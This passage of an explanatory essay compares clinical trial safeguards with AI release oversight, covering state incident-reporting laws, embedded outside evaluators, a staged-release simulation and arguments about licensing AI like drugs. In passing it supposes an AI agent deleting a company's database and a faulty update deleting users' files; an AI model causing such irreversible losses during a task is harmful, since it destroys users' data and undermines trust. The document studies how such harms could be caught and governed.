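Three American states have laws that impose duties on the largest AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. In 2028, Illinois will become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

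The deadlines are comparable with reporting times in medicine. The French authorities heard about the Rennes accident about four days after the first volunteer went to hospital, a delay that would have missed New York's deadline but met California's. But these laws are aimed at catastrophic risks, so an agent that deleted one small company's database would probably not trigger a report. None of the duties described here requires a developer to get permission before a release.

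Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of employees, according to the company's post *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The next month OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators can warn the public about a release, but they can't stop it the way an ethics committee can stop a trial from starting.

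| Safeguard in a trial | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| A protocol fixed before the first patient | A published safety framework, written by the developer |
| Simulated operating characteristics | None required for a release |
| Stopping rules | The developer's own limits, such as a maximum error rate |
| Ethics approval of the protocol and each change to it | None |
| Informed consent | Usually only general terms of service |
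| Doctors who can refuse a dose | The developer's own staff |
| Reports of serious harm | Reports of critical incidents in California and New York |
| Outside inspection | Evaluators by agreement, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |

The missing simulations would be easy to run. Suppose a developer gives an assistant a new power for 100 users, then for new groups of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. The developer ends the release after any stage in which someone reports a permanent loss. If half of the people who suffer a loss report it, about seven people on average will suffer one under this rule, whether the true rate of loss is one user in 100, one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

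If only one affected user in twenty reports the loss, the average rises to about 70. At a true rate of one in 10,000, the chance that the release reaches the last million users also rises from under 1 per cent to 57 per cent. Making losses easy to report would therefore help far more than starting with fewer users.

Consent is harder to copy from trials. A company that gives a new version to a random 1 per cent of its users rarely tells them. If it asked about every small change, people would tire of the questions and soon agree without reading. It is more reasonable to ask before tests that could cause permanent loss, and to let people who refuse keep the old version.

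### The case against copying drug regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether governments could license advanced AI systems as they license drugs. Under this kind of regulation, a company must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the next step. Companies have reason to test carefully because the regulator can refuse, and because they want their later products approved. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out such a system for AI, but they think a simple copy of drug regulation would suit it poorly.

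AI systems are harder to approve than drugs partly because they keep changing. Developers retrain their models, and customers connect them to new tools, which can change the risks. Doctors can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but reports about last month's version of an assistant may be poor evidence about this month's. If approval took a month, a coding model like Cursor's would go through many versions before the decision.

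Delay also harms people who would have benefited. While an update awaits approval, the fault it fixes may be deleting users' files, so a regulator would need to let such fixes through at once.

AI also has more varied effects than drugs do. Doctors have measured liver damage from drugs for decades and know what to look for. Regulators may not be able to list the harms an AI system could cause, let alone estimate their probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests of banks before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

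Rules also need people to enforce them. American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic. Drug regulation has enforcement gaps too. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed 26 of them five years later.

These are strong objections to approving every version of an AI system, but a trial doesn't need approval for every dose. Similarly, an outside body could approve a developer's release rule, which would specify the size of each stage, the harms that count, the length of each pause and the result that ends the release. The developer could then update its software every week under that rule, and would need new approval only to change the rule or give the system a new kind of power.

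BOIN is a partial precedent, because the FDA reviewed the design once and many trials can now use it. But that review took 21 months and covered a rule that fits in a small table. A release rule would have to cover many kinds of harm, so it would be more practical to start with one harm that is easy to define, such as the permanent deletion of users' files.
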